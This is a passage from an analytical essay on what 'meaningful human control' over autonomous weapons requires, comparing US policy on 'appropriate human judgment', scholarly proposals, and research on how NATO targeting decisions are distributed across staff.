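The four lists do not settle the matter either. The launch fails ICRAC's conditions, since nobody has full awareness of the area. Horowitz and Scharre would ask whether the launchers knew enough to judge the attack lawful, which again depends on what they could feasibly have found out about the apartments. For Article 36, the size of the area and the length of the search both reduce control, but it cannot specify by how much. The Red Cross's factors include limits on targets, area and time, and the munition has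 all three, but the list gives no standard for whether they are strict enough. Appeals to existing practice do not help much. CNAS's *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force* (2014) treats Harpy as a notable exception to the general absence of autonomous weapons, so it is hardly typical of the weapons that armed forces have long used without controversy.

Applying Crootof's floor requires knowing what the armed force would do instead, which a commander cannot learn from the phrase "meaningful human control". If the alternative is a pilot who can see the apartments and hold fire, stricter control also improves precautions, and her worry does not arise. But if the pilot would drop a much larger bomb from far away to avoid the air defences, a ban on the munition would put the dozen families in greater danger.

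Her argument about accountability applies more directly. If the launchers studied the area carefully and missed the apartment block, they acted neither intentionally nor recklessly, and no one would be criminally liable for the deaths. A war torts regime could still require their state to pay compensation.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would prohibit the launch without needing any of these facts, because the munition loiters, picks its own target at level 5, and has limits of space and time far too loose for the exception. They would accept a version like Harop if an operator used the video to choose the radar. Their default would also prohibit the original munition over open sea, even if only enemy warships there carried the radar. The prohibition would protect no civilians there, and the force might have to send pilots against the ships' air defences instead. Crootof would count the danger to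 those pilots as a reason to reject the rule. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to make the decision, because there are sailors aboard the ships.

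## The United States objection: no single level of control fits every weapon

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose that a person choose the target of nearly every weapon until states agree on exceptions. The United States opposes any such default. It argues that the right amount of human involvement depends on the weapon and the task, and that a debate about "control" does not address what matters. Masoud Zamani, a lecturer in international law, agrees with much of this objection but would keep the concept of meaningful human control for some purposes. Heather Roff, who helped develop the concept in its early years, thinks it never required what its critics claim.

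### Judgment instead of control

The American standard is slightly older than the campaigners' phrase. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), a directive on autonomy in weapons, required weapons to be designed so that the people in charge of them could exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The department kept this requirement when it rewrote the directive in January 2023. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original, noted in a 2023 CNAS commentary that the phrase was central to the American position at the UN.

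The United States makes its full case against "control" in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a working paper for the Group of Governmental Experts. The paper separates control over a weapon from judgment about the use of force. An operator might command every function of a weapon but exercise hardly any judgment, pressing the approval button by reflex each time the machine recommends a strike. Taking control away from a person can also serve that person's intentions. When an aircraft is about to hit the ground, a US Air Force system takes full control from the pilot for a few seconds to prevent the crash, as the pilot wants, and gives it back once the danger has passed.

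The reflexive operator is an odd example to use against meaningful human control, because Moyes used almost the same one to explain why the phrase includes the word "meaningful". Both sides think this operator contributes nothing of value, but the United States concludes that control is not enough, while Moyes concluded that the operator was not really in control. The example is a much stronger objection to "control" alone than to the full phrase.

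In the working paper, the United States next argues that control is only a means. Treaties on weapons aim at distinction, proportionality and precautions, and the United States finds none that seeks human control for its own sake or sets a general standard for how people operate weapons. The 1907 Hague Convention on submarine mines comes close, because it forbids unanchored contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. This shows that a loss of control can be a legal reason to restrict a weapon. But the one-hour limit applies to only one kind of weapon, which fits the American view that what works for one system is little guide to what works for another.

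The United States also denies that automation reduces human control over force. A gunner who fires an ordinary artillery shell decides roughly where it will land. The SMArt 155 shell can sense a programmed category of target and guide itself there, so the explosion is more likely to happen where the commander wants it, even though nobody steers the shell. Defensive weapons such as Phalanx and Patriot hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. The United States expects more such cases as engineering improves and fears that a fixed standard would soon be outdated. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, it added that new restrictions could favour older "dumb" weapons that put civilians at greater risk.

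A common standard can still apply to weapons that need different amounts of human involvement. The duty to take "feasible" precautions applies to every attack, but it requires very different things of a bomber crew and a soldier under fire. Meaningful human control could work in the same way. The United States refused to accept the chair's formula in the Geneva talks, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", even though the formula explicitly allowed for this variation. So the United States objects to the word "control", however it is qualified, as well as to a single fixed level.

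### What "appropriate" requires

The Department of Defense's rewritten directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines "failure", "fielding" and even "operator" in its glossary, but not "appropriate levels of human judgment". Human Rights Watch (2023) called this a missed opportunity, and the Arms Control Association also noted the omission. The United States replies that the term is deliberately flexible, because what is appropriate can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon.

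The directive does set out procedures for applying the phrase. Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must do so again before the armed forces receive them. They must verify that the design allows appropriate judgment and that the weapon will finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or prompt an operator for further input. Testers must try the weapon against an enemy who adapts. The controls must show operators which actions they perform and which the machine performs. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a crewed ship or a base against incoming missiles, such as Phalanx. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

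This settles who decides what is appropriate but gives those people little guidance on how to decide. The procedure also caused confusion. In an article for War on the Rocks, a former official whose office rewrote the directive recalls that many people inside the Pentagon thought the 2012 version prohibited autonomous weapons, while campaigners outside imagined a secret stockpile of them. Lawfare likewise describes leaders in the department who treated the review as a barrier to development. Their confusion was more about the review than the word "appropriate", but the policy was still unclear within the department that wrote it after ten years of practice.

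A national policy is also easy to change. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the definitions without replacing them. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reported that a Senate committee, also in June, approved a defence bill that stressed human judgment and ultimate human responsibility while urging the department to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. Annual revision suits a fast-moving technology, but it also lets one government loosen the standard on its own, which it could not do with a treaty.

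At the March 2026 session of the negotiations, the American delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead, according to Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's *Human Responsibility Retained* (Lieber Institute, 2026).

In 2023 the United States and six allies submitted draft articles that suggest what "good faith" might involve. The United States summarised them in its submission the following year. Under the articles, a combatant who relies on a machine to identify, select or attack targets must do so in good faith, given the information available, and with due diligence. Whether the reliance is lawful may depend on how well the function is likely to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. These factors are more useful to a commander than the word "appropriate", because a commander could at least use test results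 to compare the weapon with other ways of attacking the same target.

But a person can act carefully and in good faith without the power to affect what happens, which is part of control. Under Pakistan's distinction between judgement and control, the American wording covers the legal questions but not the means of acting on the answers. A careful officer who learns after launch that a school bus has entered the area would satisfy the proposed phrase even if nobody could call the weapon back. The directive goes a little further by requiring clear procedures for deactivating a weapon's functions. The United States could therefore accept some language about control without changing its practice much.

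### Masoud Zamani: a framework for design and review

Others have reason to distrust the United States' argument because it has weapons to protect, but Masoud Zamani of the University of British Columbia makes some of the same criticisms in the Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* (2025). He calls human control an important precondition for regulating these weapons, but he thinks its supporters have not yet turned it into a clear, enforceable standard.

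He traces part of the trouble to the 2013 paper by the campaign group Article 36, which used the phrase in two senses. The group asked Britain to commit to meaningful human control "over individual attacks", and then asked it not to develop systems "that could undertake attacks without meaningful human control". Control is something people exercise when they attack in the first request, but a test for prohibiting a weapon in the second. An attentive crew might well control each use of Phalanx, which would satisfy the first request. But Phalanx could also fire with nobody watching, so the second request, read literally, would rule out developing it.

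Zamani connects the first sense with weapons reviews under Article 36 of the Protocol. This connection is hard to follow, because reviewers finish their work before any attack and so cannot judge one. The duty to take precautions under Article 57 is a closer match. But Zamani is right that the group moved from a demand about conduct to a demand about machines without explaining how the two were related.

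More than a decade later, states were still mixing different kinds of requirement. In 2024 the UN Secretary-General collected their views in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). Zamani lists six things that, according to this report, people must retain:

- enough information about the weapon and its surroundings to comply with international law
- the ability to exercise judgement as far as humanitarian law requires
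- the ability to limit the types of task and target
- the ability to restrict how long, where and on what scale the weapon operates
- the ability to change the weapon's objectives or missions
- the ability to interrupt or deactivate the weapon

Some of these are legal duties and others are technical features. An engineer can test whether a weapon has a working off switch, but not whether people have exercised judgement "to the extent required" by humanitarian law, because that depends on what the law requires. Zamani asks whether the phrase refers only to existing rules or also to rules that states have yet to make. If it refers only to existing rules, it adds nothing to them, a problem that Crootof's comparison of earlier lists had exposed.

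The list also suits some systems better than others. Zamani distinguishes munitions, platforms and what he calls operational systems, which can plan military action. A munition that has begun its attack usually cannot return, so it may fail the requirement that people can interrupt an attack. Yet he thinks accountability is comparatively easy, because a person activated the munition. A platform such as an armed ground vehicle may carry out many attacks, so it makes more sense to require that people can change its mission. But they can change it only while the link to the vehicle works, and Zamani notes that remote control of Russia's Uran-9 combat robot often failed in Syria.

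A single level of control is hardest to apply to planning software, which could do the work of an entire military staff long before anyone fires a weapon. Zamani asks whether meaningful human control would prohibit such software or merely require safeguards such as an off switch. An off switch would achieve little if officers had already issued orders based on the plan. They would need a chance to examine and reject the plan, which the list does not mention.

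Zamani is a little harsh on the Secretary-General, who was not proposing a legal test. His report summarised the views of 73 states and 33 civil society organisations (Klare and Liang, 2024, *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*), without prejudice to any state's position. A summary of so many submissions was bound to include different kinds of items, which would need considerable sorting before the list could become a rule.

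Zamani concludes that meaningful human control works better as a structural framework than as a battlefield standard. He compares it with the tests that international courts use to decide whether a state controlled an armed group. Those tests help determine whether the group's acts count as the state's own, but nobody would use them to decide whether a particular officer is guilty of aiding a crime. Similarly, he thinks human control can guide the people who design, review and regulate autonomous weapons, but cannot determine whether a commander should launch one. States would apply it through regular weapons reviews and a ban on systems that cannot comply with the law. Before deployment, they would also make sure that users understood the weapon and that it had safeguards suited to its surroundings.

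The division is less clean than the analogy implies, because reviewers can attach conditions that a commander must obey in battle. A reviewer might, for example, approve a weapon only for searches of up to ten minutes over open water. Such conditions can serve much of the purpose of a battlefield rule, but reviewers cannot assess a particular launch with particular people nearby. Zamani leaves that assessment to the existing rules on targeting, as would the United States. However, he would have states build human control into design and review, while the United States will not use the term even there.

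### Heather Roff: processes and rules, not physical control

Zamani supports his structural reading by quoting Roff, who worked on meaningful human control with Moyes from 2014. In the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she complains that academics, politicians and campaigners have misunderstood the concept for a decade. By her account, "human control" always meant the processes and rules by which people manage the use of force, not a requirement that someone push a button for each shot. Like Crootof, she notes that nobody fully controls a weapon after releasing it. She considers it wrong-headed, and possibly inhumane, to prefer an unguided mortar to a more accurate system merely because a person fired the mortar.

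The United States could agree with nearly all of this. Roff thinks that the US arguments against manual control are sound, but that she and Moyes never proposed manual control.

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), a briefing paper by Roff and Moyes for the Geneva talks, divides control into three stages. It predates accounts that follow control through a weapon's whole life cycle. In the first stage, before a war, people exercise control through design, development, purchasing and training. Engineers make the weapon reliable and predictable. They also have to say where it is suitable for use, since a weapon that is predictable at sea may not be in a town. Roff and Moyes recall that biologists stopped some research on recombinant DNA in the 1970s because they feared the results, but doubt that weapons developers will show similar restraint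 unless somebody outside requires it.

During a war, control means that a commander understands the military objective, the weapon and the place where it will operate, and weighs the likely result against the risk of unwanted harm. The commander must do this at the tactical level for each attack, so a general who approves a campaign does not control the attacks within it just by approving it. A weapon may not begin another attack unless a person orders it to.

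After a war, or after an attack goes wrong, control means that identifiable people answer for what happened. A commander's liability for crimes by subordinates already depends on whether the commander had "effective control" over them. Roff and Moyes suggest building on such rules and treating the weapon as a tool, never as a responsible agent. Roff compares advanced systems to the marine mammals that navies use to find mines. An operator who failed to train or look after such an animal properly might be guilty of dereliction of duty.

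In a separate paper in December 2016, Roff argued that meaningful human control and "appropriate human judgment" are equivalent. She agrees with American military lawyers that the duties of distinction and proportionality fall on people, not weapons. American doctrine distinguishes positive control, which ensures that forces carry out authorised instructions, from negative control, which prevents unauthorised use. In Roff's view, both kinds concern authority, and the real disagreement about autonomous weapons is over which tasks a commander may delegate.

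British policy gives her view some support. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, one British defence document requires "appropriate human oversight", while the wider policy refers to "meaningful human control" through "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry evidently sees no conflict between the two wordings.

The 2016 briefing paper is nevertheless stricter than American policy because it requires a human order and a human legal judgment for every attack. The directive requires only that a weapon keep to the time and area its commander intended, and within those limits the weapon may attack one target after another. How much the two differ depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes admit that the law does not define an attack's boundaries in practical terms and that one attack may involve several targets. If a government treats a two-hour search for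 radars as a single attack, the difference largely disappears. Like the group Article 36, Roff and Moyes wanted a requirement of human control partly to prevent governments from defining an attack so broadly, and the American standard contains nothing comparable.

Roff also cannot settle the meaning of the phrase by recalling what she and Moyes intended. She reports that Moyes privately called it a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table, and a concept chosen for that purpose was always likely to take on other meanings. ICRAC's 2014 conditions required a means of stopping any attack quickly, and Amoroso and Tamburrini want a person to select most targets. Both are proposing something more demanding under the same name, rather than misreading Roff.

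Her stages also fit Zamani's conclusion less well than his quotation suggests. Design and accountability belong to a structural framework, but the duty to judge each attack is a battlefield test. Roff and Moyes treated that duty as the reason for the other two.

### Whether other words would be clearer

If Roff is right that the two phrases mean much the same, the American one should be about as vague. Mako and Al-Thani give reasons to think it is, though they are broadly sympathetic to the American position. They illustrate that position with a destroyer's crew in the Red Sea that launches a loitering munition towards a suspected hostile vessel. The munition identifies and tracks the vessel, and the operator exercises judgment before authorising the attack. Because a person approves this attack, even ICRAC might accept it if the operator had enough time and information. The example does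 not show how the American standard would apply to a weapon that nobody supervises.

Mako and Al-Thani also say that, in practice, the directive requires commanders and operators to be able to understand, intervene in and override the system when necessary, but the text requires less than that. It requires procedures for deactivation, and weapons that use AI must have some means of disengaging if they behave in unintended ways. Yet its definition of autonomous weapons covers systems that no operator supervises, and it has no general rule that a person must be able to override each attack. If two specialists can read such a duty into "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase is not obviously clearer than "meaningful human control".

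Mako and Al-Thani worry mainly about the volume of targets to review. In Gaza, Israeli personnel reportedly spent about twenty seconds on each target that software had recommended. The United States would presumably call that reflexive button-pressing, not judgment. But its standard sets no minimum time or amount of information, so an officer who is falling behind has nothing definite to cite when asking for a slower pace. They recommend minimum review protocols, software that can better explain its recommendations, and tiered requirements for control over high-risk functions. The tiered requirements would bring back fixed levels of control for some tasks, which the United States has opposed all along.

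One recurring American argument is that fixed standards would handicap American forces against enemies who ignore them. The same objection could be made to every restraint in war, including the ban on chemical weapons, so it does not show that "control" is a worse standard than "judgment".

China's position also suggests that the choice of phrase matters less than the threshold for prohibiting a weapon. In the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), Mako explains that Chinese diplomats endorse meaningful human control but would prohibit a weapon only if it is lethal, operates without any possibility of human intervention, cannot be stopped, has indiscriminate effects and evolves in an uncontrolled way. A weapon that lacks one of these traits needs only "appropriate" human involvement. China therefore accepts the phrase that the United States rejects, but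 keeps about as much freedom to build weapons as the United States does.

In *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Arthur Holland Michel (2026) proposes replacing "meaningful" human control with "mindful" human control. He objects that "meaningful" is vague and too passive, because a military could install a kill switch and appoint a responsible commander without ever requiring anyone to think. A mindful operator is present, conscious and undistracted, and notices when tiredness, stress or bias is affecting a decision and when there is too little information to make one. The weapon's controls can help, for instance by requiring the operator to check with other sources that no civilians are near the target before approving an attack. Holland Michel also reports a similar proposal by Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute, who prefers "meaningful human deliberation".

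Holland Michel's proposal gives investigators more guidance than the word "appropriate" does, because they could ask whether an operator had made the required checks or had simply trusted the machine. He claims that mindfulness sets a measurable standard, but these checks are easier to measure than an operator's state of mind. An operator can also concentrate fully and still not know what is around the target.

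Speed is a bigger problem. Holland Michel writes that nobody can rush a mindful act, but a Phalanx crew may have only seconds to act. Either such weapons are unacceptable, or it is enough for the crew to be mindful when it switches on the automatic mode. The second answer seems more sensible, but it reopens the question of how long before an attack a person may make the decision. Holland Michel concedes that it may be too late to replace the word "meaningful", but offers mindfulness as at least a way to judge whether control is meaningful.

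### Launching the radar hunter

Under the American directive, the munition that searches 100 square kilometres for two hours is clearly an autonomous weapon system. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks is such a group, but a model of tank is not, and the same must be true of a model of radar. The munition fits none of the exemptions for defensive or non-lethal systems, so it would need senior approval twice unless it had already received that approval or the deputy secretary granted a waiver.

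The United States drew this line less carefully in its 2018 working paper. It listed the HARM, a missile that homes in on enemy radar, among common weapons that sense a category of target, and it denied that using them delegates decisions to machines. The HARM can count as semi-autonomous under the directive if an aircrew fires it at a radar already chosen and takes care that no other radar is likely to be in the missile's view. The munition's crew cannot take the same care over such a large area for two hours, and does not know which radar the munition will attack. The denial is therefore persuasive for the missile but much less so for the munition.

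Classification does not decide whether the launch is appropriate. The factors in the American draft articles help somewhat. The munition should be good at finding radars, and the launch may be urgent if the radar is threatening aircraft. A version with a video link might be a safer alternative. But the munition does not assess nearby civilians, so its users cannot rely on it for that in good faith and must make their own assessment before launch. If they study the area carefully but miss the apartment block, they have probably still shown "good faith human judgement and care", and the phrase does not require them to be able to call the munition back.

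The strike might still count as an "unintended engagement" under the directive, even though the munition hit the kind of radar it was looking for. The term includes unacceptable harm to civilians beyond what the law and the commander's intent allow. If the strike did count, reviewers would have reason to forbid searches near towns. Zamani would also expect humans to exercise control at that review stage. The munition meets his list's requirements for limits on targets, area and time, but without a data link nobody can change its mission or interrupt it. He would not expect the commander to use the list to decide whether to launch.

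Holland Michel's operator would look for civilians before approving the attack. That works if someone sees the radar and the apartments before approving the dive. Here the crew can only consider the risk to civilians across the whole search area, because no one makes a further decision once the munition finds the radar.

Roff and Moyes would object to the size of the area and the length of the search, because both make it harder for the commander to predict the result. Their ban on moving from one attack to another would not apply to this munition, which destroys itself in its first attack, but it would apply to a reusable drone carrying several missiles on the same search. After the drone destroyed one radar, Roff and Moyes would require a new human order before it attacked another, unless both strikes were part of a single attack. The American directive would let the drone continue for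 as long as its commander had intended.

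## Merel Ekelhof: targeting decisions are spread across many people

The argument over "control" and "judgment" is mostly about what a commander or an operator must do. Merel Ekelhof, who studied military targeting as a doctoral researcher at VU University Amsterdam, thinks this leaves out most of the people who make important targeting decisions. In the Western militaries she studied, many people make these decisions, often before anyone has picked a weapon. The pilot who drops the bomb may never see the target and may rely entirely on other people's legal assessments. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Ekelhof concluded that meaningful human control is "not the only, or the best, approach" to describing the human role.

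### Fieldwork among targeting staff

The Dutch ministries of defence and foreign affairs commissioned Ekelhof's research. For *Lifting the Fog of Targeting* (2018), she interviewed and talked informally with over fifty practitioners, including intelligence officers, planners, operators, legal advisers and commanders. She also attended targeting courses and conferences, took part in war games and watched exercises and simulations. Some of NATO's targeting doctrine is public, but it leaves much to professional judgement, and Ekelhof wanted to learn how practitioners apply it.

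Readers have to take much of Ekelhof's account on trust because she keeps her interviewees' identities confidential. The Dutch defence ministry also cleared the article for release. She uses the interviews to explain how targeting works, not to measure how often staff follow the doctrine. Her account covers NATO countries and mainly "deliberate" targeting, in which staff have time to plan. She leaves out self-defence, such as a crew using Phalanx against an incoming missile, because it involves no elaborate targeting process. Her findings may not hold for armed groups without planning staff or legal advisers.

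### How NATO chooses a target

NATO's process begins with politicians. The North Atlantic Council, where the member states are represented, decides that a military intervention is necessary, sets its aims and approves broad "target sets", such as air defences or military supplies. A joint force commander then runs the campaign through a cycle of six phases:

1. The commander turns the political aims into military objectives and tasks.
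2. Staff develop a list of targets that would serve those objectives.
3. Specialists match each target with a weapon or a non-lethal method and estimate the collateral damage.
4. The commander gives final approval and assigns the targets to particular forces.
5. Those forces plan the mission in detail and carry it out.
6. Analysts assess the results, which may change the objectives.

The phases overlap, and staff often go back to an earlier one. Ekelhof focuses mostly on phase 2, where she thinks people really select targets. Analysts study how the enemy's forces and infrastructure depend on one another, which can take many months. Other staff check that the intelligence is correct and that each proposed target fits the commander's objectives, the rules of engagement and the law. A board that can include legal and political advisers then discusses the targets, and the commander approves,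 rejects or suspends each one.

In NATO's targeting cycle, staff can select a target months before the attack, without knowing whether anyone will bomb it, jam it or leave it alone. People debating autonomous weapons, however, usually describe selecting targets as a "critical function" of the weapon. An intelligence specialist at the Pentagon told Ekelhof that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting. She is not sure the figure is accurate, but it gives an idea of how much targeting happens far from any weapon.

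### A bombing through cloud at night

In a 2018 post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, Ekelhof follows one mission through the targeting cycle. An F-16 pilot has to attack a military compound with JDAMs, bombs that use satellite navigation to steer themselves to programmed coordinates. Ekelhof put this illustrative example together largely from interviews, because little has been written about what aircrews do at this stage.

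Before take-off, the pilot receives a package that includes a description of the compound, its coordinates, the aim points, the recommended weapons and an estimate of collateral damage, which is low if the pilot applies the planned safeguards. The forecast is for thick cloud and heavy rain. The pilot knows quite a lot about the target, but all of it comes from other people.

The flight follows six steps, which the military calls find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. To *find* the compound, the pilot flies towards the programmed coordinates until the bombs can reach it. To *fix* a target, a crew normally points its sensors at it and confirms what it is. In such weather, the pilot typically makes no visual check and relies on the aircraft's systems, the bombs' guidance and the approval that headquarters gave before take-off. The compound does not move, so there is little to *track*.

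In the *target* step, someone normally considers the law, the likely collateral damage and the risk to friendly forces. Intelligence staff, legal advisers and the commander have already done this, so the pilot only has to load the coordinates and the angle, course and speed at which the bombs should hit. Because the risk of collateral damage is low, the pilot may have permission to strike without asking again.

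To *engage*, the pilot waits for the aircraft's computer to suggest the best moment and then presses the release switch. The bombs then steer themselves. Cloud may also prevent the pilot from *assessing* much more than whether the bombs hit, so other people may have to determine the damage.

The pilot never gathers intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is lawful, and knows exactly where the aircraft is but almost nothing about what is happening under the cloud. The intelligence analysts know why the compound matters, and the legal adviser knows why the attack seemed lawful when the commander approved it, but none of them is watching when the bombs fall. Nobody in the chain has the full awareness of the target area that ICRAC's 2014 conditions require.

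This matters if the situation changes. Ekelhof mentions a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre but leave a week later, and local people then start to move back in. If civilians moved into the compound after the commander approved the attack, the pilot would not see them. Someone else would have to notice and call the pilot in time.

### Whether the pilot was in control

The pilot looks much like Moyes's button-presser, but Ekelhof thinks people could reasonably disagree about whether this pilot exercised meaningful human control.

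Suppose the pilot did not have control. The mission is routine, and states that talk about *maintaining* human control assume they already have it when they use crewed aircraft, so a test that this mission fails would misdescribe how militaries control force. Now suppose the pilot did have control, because the briefing gave enough information to expect a particular effect on a known target. Then pressing a button on a computer's cue can be enough, as long as other people have done their work properly. Either way, examining only the pilot does not show whether the attack was under control. Ekelhof would instead ask how the military as an organisation ensures control over its most important targeting decisions.

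This is a strong argument against anyone who expects the operator to know everything and make every judgement, but few advocates of human control went that far. In a 2013 paper, the campaign group Article 36 asked for adequate information for "a human operator, and others responsible for attack planning", a passage the legal scholar Lena Trabucco quotes in a 2023 article for the Modern War Institute. ICRAC wrote of a commander *or* operator, and Roff says that control always meant processes and rules. Ekelhof may be right that discussion in Geneva concentrated on the operator and the moment of attack, but that does not make this focus part of the concept.

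One could also accept that the pilot lacked control and conclude that military practice should change. This is hard to argue from Ekelhof's example, because the target is fixed, the risk to civilians is low and several people have checked the plan. Her brief description of "dynamic" targeting, which deals with targets that appear at short notice, gives more reason for concern. A pilot on such a mission may take off knowing only which area to patrol, and may later attack a target without knowing what kind it is or why someone wants it destroyed. Other people may know, but they have had much less time to check. Dynamic targeting is normal practice, but it may still involve too little control.

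A bigger limitation of the example is that people chose where the bombs would go. Analysts studied the compound, specialists estimated the harm around it and a commander approved the attack. On Amoroso and Tamburrini's scale, the mission would count as level 1, the highest level of human control. The example shows that the person who selects the target need not be the one who releases the weapon, but it does not show that planning provides enough human control when the weapon will find a target that nobody has examined, and Ekelhof does not claim that it does.

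### Control without a single controller

Ekelhof suggests that "distributed control" better describes what militaries do. By this she means control "spread across a range of individuals (and sometimes technologies)" who work in different phases of targeting. She thinks meaningful human control could still help determine what is acceptable, but only if people apply it to the whole targeting process. She warns that new rules could weaken existing law if their drafters misunderstand how targeting works.

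Her approach has the advantage of covering technology that isn't a weapon. Ekelhof compares looking only at the use of weapons to doing a jigsaw while staring at one corner through a straw. When she wrote, American analysts could process only 10 to 15 percent of the video that drones collected, and the Pentagon had set up Project Maven to develop software to help identify and label what the footage showed. A person would still approve every attack, but software that selects which images an analyst sees, or labels someone in them as a combatant, can influence which targets reach the commander.

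She also cites research by the Center for Naval Analyses on American drone missions in Pakistan and Afghanistan. It found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not just on the drone. This supports her view that better control often has to come from people other than the operator, although it does not show how a military should divide the work.

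Any organised military has some distributed control, so a government could point to its programmers, planners and commanders and claim that humans were in control of almost any weapon. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly call the "wider loop" position that the Netherlands took in the Geneva talks overly permissive. Under that position, commanders exercise meaningful human control when they plan an attack. Ekelhof's account is open to the same criticism unless somebody adds a minimum standard, and she leaves that task to others.

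Emily Defina, a legal adviser at the ICRC, accepts in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that militaries should build safeguards into design, purchasing and training. But she says that human input in earlier phases "cannot substitute for this control in use", because the law requires judgements about the circumstances of a particular attack. Her standard would be too strict for the F-16 mission if it meant that the pilot had to make those judgements. It is much more convincing for autonomous weapons, the subject of her article. The F-16's planners could judge the circumstances in advance because they knew which building the bombs would hit, but planners can judge less in advance when a weapon chooses among targets.

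### Whether responsibility disappears among many people

If many people share control, it may be hard to hold any of them responsible. Ekelhof expects new technology to make people and machines links in a chain, where each decision limits what the next person can do. Superiors or developers might then take on more responsibility, but she warns that the result could also be "a lack of accountability". GIGA, a research institute in Hamburg, puts it more strongly, describing "an accountability void" when responsibility for an autonomous weapon is divided among commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers, none of whom understands or controls the system well enough to be legally culpable.

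The F-16 mission involves no autonomous weapon, but dividing the work among people could still produce an accountability gap. Suppose the compound turns out to be a school. An analyst misread a photograph, and the colleague who checked the intelligence missed the mistake. The legal adviser assessed the target that the analyst had described, the commander relied on both of them, and the pilot relied on everyone. Each person may have behaved reasonably, in which case nobody committed a crime.

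But if the analyst had warned the commander that the building might be a school, and the commander had approved the attack without a further check, the number of other people involved would not excuse the commander. Article 57 already places duties on planners as well as on those who decide, although it is less clear who must verify what. Ekelhof adds that shared responsibility gives people more chances to check one another's work. An organisation that records who supplied, checked and approved each piece of information can usually find out where a mistake began.

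*What Level of Human Control Over Autonomous Weapon Systems is Required*, published by the European Society of International Law, takes the stricter view that a weapon should depend on a person's input in real time. It argues that if a weapon selects targets, makes legal judgements and releases force without human input, it is difficult or impossible to establish what the operator intended. Real-time input would make it easier to prove what the operator meant to attack, but the F-16 pilot's input would show little except that the pilot trusted the briefing. To find out why the military attacked a school, an investigator would have to look at phase 2.

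The greater danger is that nobody makes a decision because everyone assumes somebody else has made it. The developers of a weapon might expect commanders to keep it away from towns, while the commanders expect the developers to have made it safe to use there. Distributed control can prevent this only if the military decides in advance who is responsible for each judgement.

### Trabucco: developers, commanders and operators

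Lena Trabucco takes up this task in a three-part series in the journal *International Law Studies*, with one article each on developers, commanders and operators. She begins earlier than Ekelhof, whose cycle starts with a political decision to use force. By then, engineers have made many of the choices that determine how a weapon behaves.

Trabucco summarises the series in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. Developers choose the learning method and training data, and design the operator's screen. If the data do not represent the place where the weapon will be used, it may systematically misidentify targets, so she wants lawyers involved from the beginning. Commanders decide whether to use the weapon and set limits on its targets, area and time. They need to know when the weapon is likely to fail, but they do not need to write code, just as they do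 not need to understand the physics of a bullet.

Operators can guide the weapon, observe it and stop it. They are the last safeguard, but Trabucco thinks that in some ways they have the least control of the three groups. They may get tired, trust the machine too readily or have too little time to react. A badly designed screen can make their power to intervene "more symbolic than substantive". She concludes that "no single actor bears all responsibility" and that states should specify which people exercise judgement, when and where.

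Trabucco's approach improves on distributed control because it gives different people different jobs. It is fairly close to the three stages that Roff and Moyes described in 2016, but it separates commanders from operators and says less about what happens after an attack. The questions she leaves open include how well each group must do its job, whether one group's good work can make up for another's failure, and how to put "meaningful" into practice.

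Trabucco's 2023 article illustrates the second problem with an example. An AI-enabled Reaper drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and asks for permission to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and the drone attacks with one second left, killing six noncombatants. She says that asking whether the operator had meaningful human control is the wrong question because it leaves out the developers and the planner who authorised the drone to strike in remote areas.

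She is right that the operator was not the main problem. Somebody designed or configured the drone so that it could attack without an answer. The obvious remedy is to make it wait for one. Article 36 proposed this in 2013 when it asked for "a positive action by a human operator". Trabucco objects that such a requirement would take away the speed that makes autonomy useful. Losing that speed would be a serious disadvantage in some kinds of combat, but in this example the noncombatants died because the drone acted so quickly. The example supports her case for looking at the whole life of a weapon, and also the older case for requiring a human decision just before an attack.

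### Davidovic: one person's control can reduce another's

Jovana Davidovic, a philosopher at the University of Iowa, also thinks people can control a weapon in several ways. In *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare*, Davidovic (2025) calls for a careful taxonomy of these types of control, because most policies for reducing the risks of military AI rely on human control or judgement. Without a taxonomy, two governments could both promise human control when one means testing a weapon before deployment and the other means having a person approve every target.

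Her earlier work shows how human involvement varies. *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) describes CODE, an American programme for groups of drones that work together under one person's supervision. On a search-and-destroy mission, that person draws a box for the drones to search, confirms the targets they find and accepts the plan of attack. On ships with the Aegis defence system, the commander instead chooses settings in advance and so does not have to make every decision. These settings can give Aegis more autonomy against one type of threat and require more human involvement against another.

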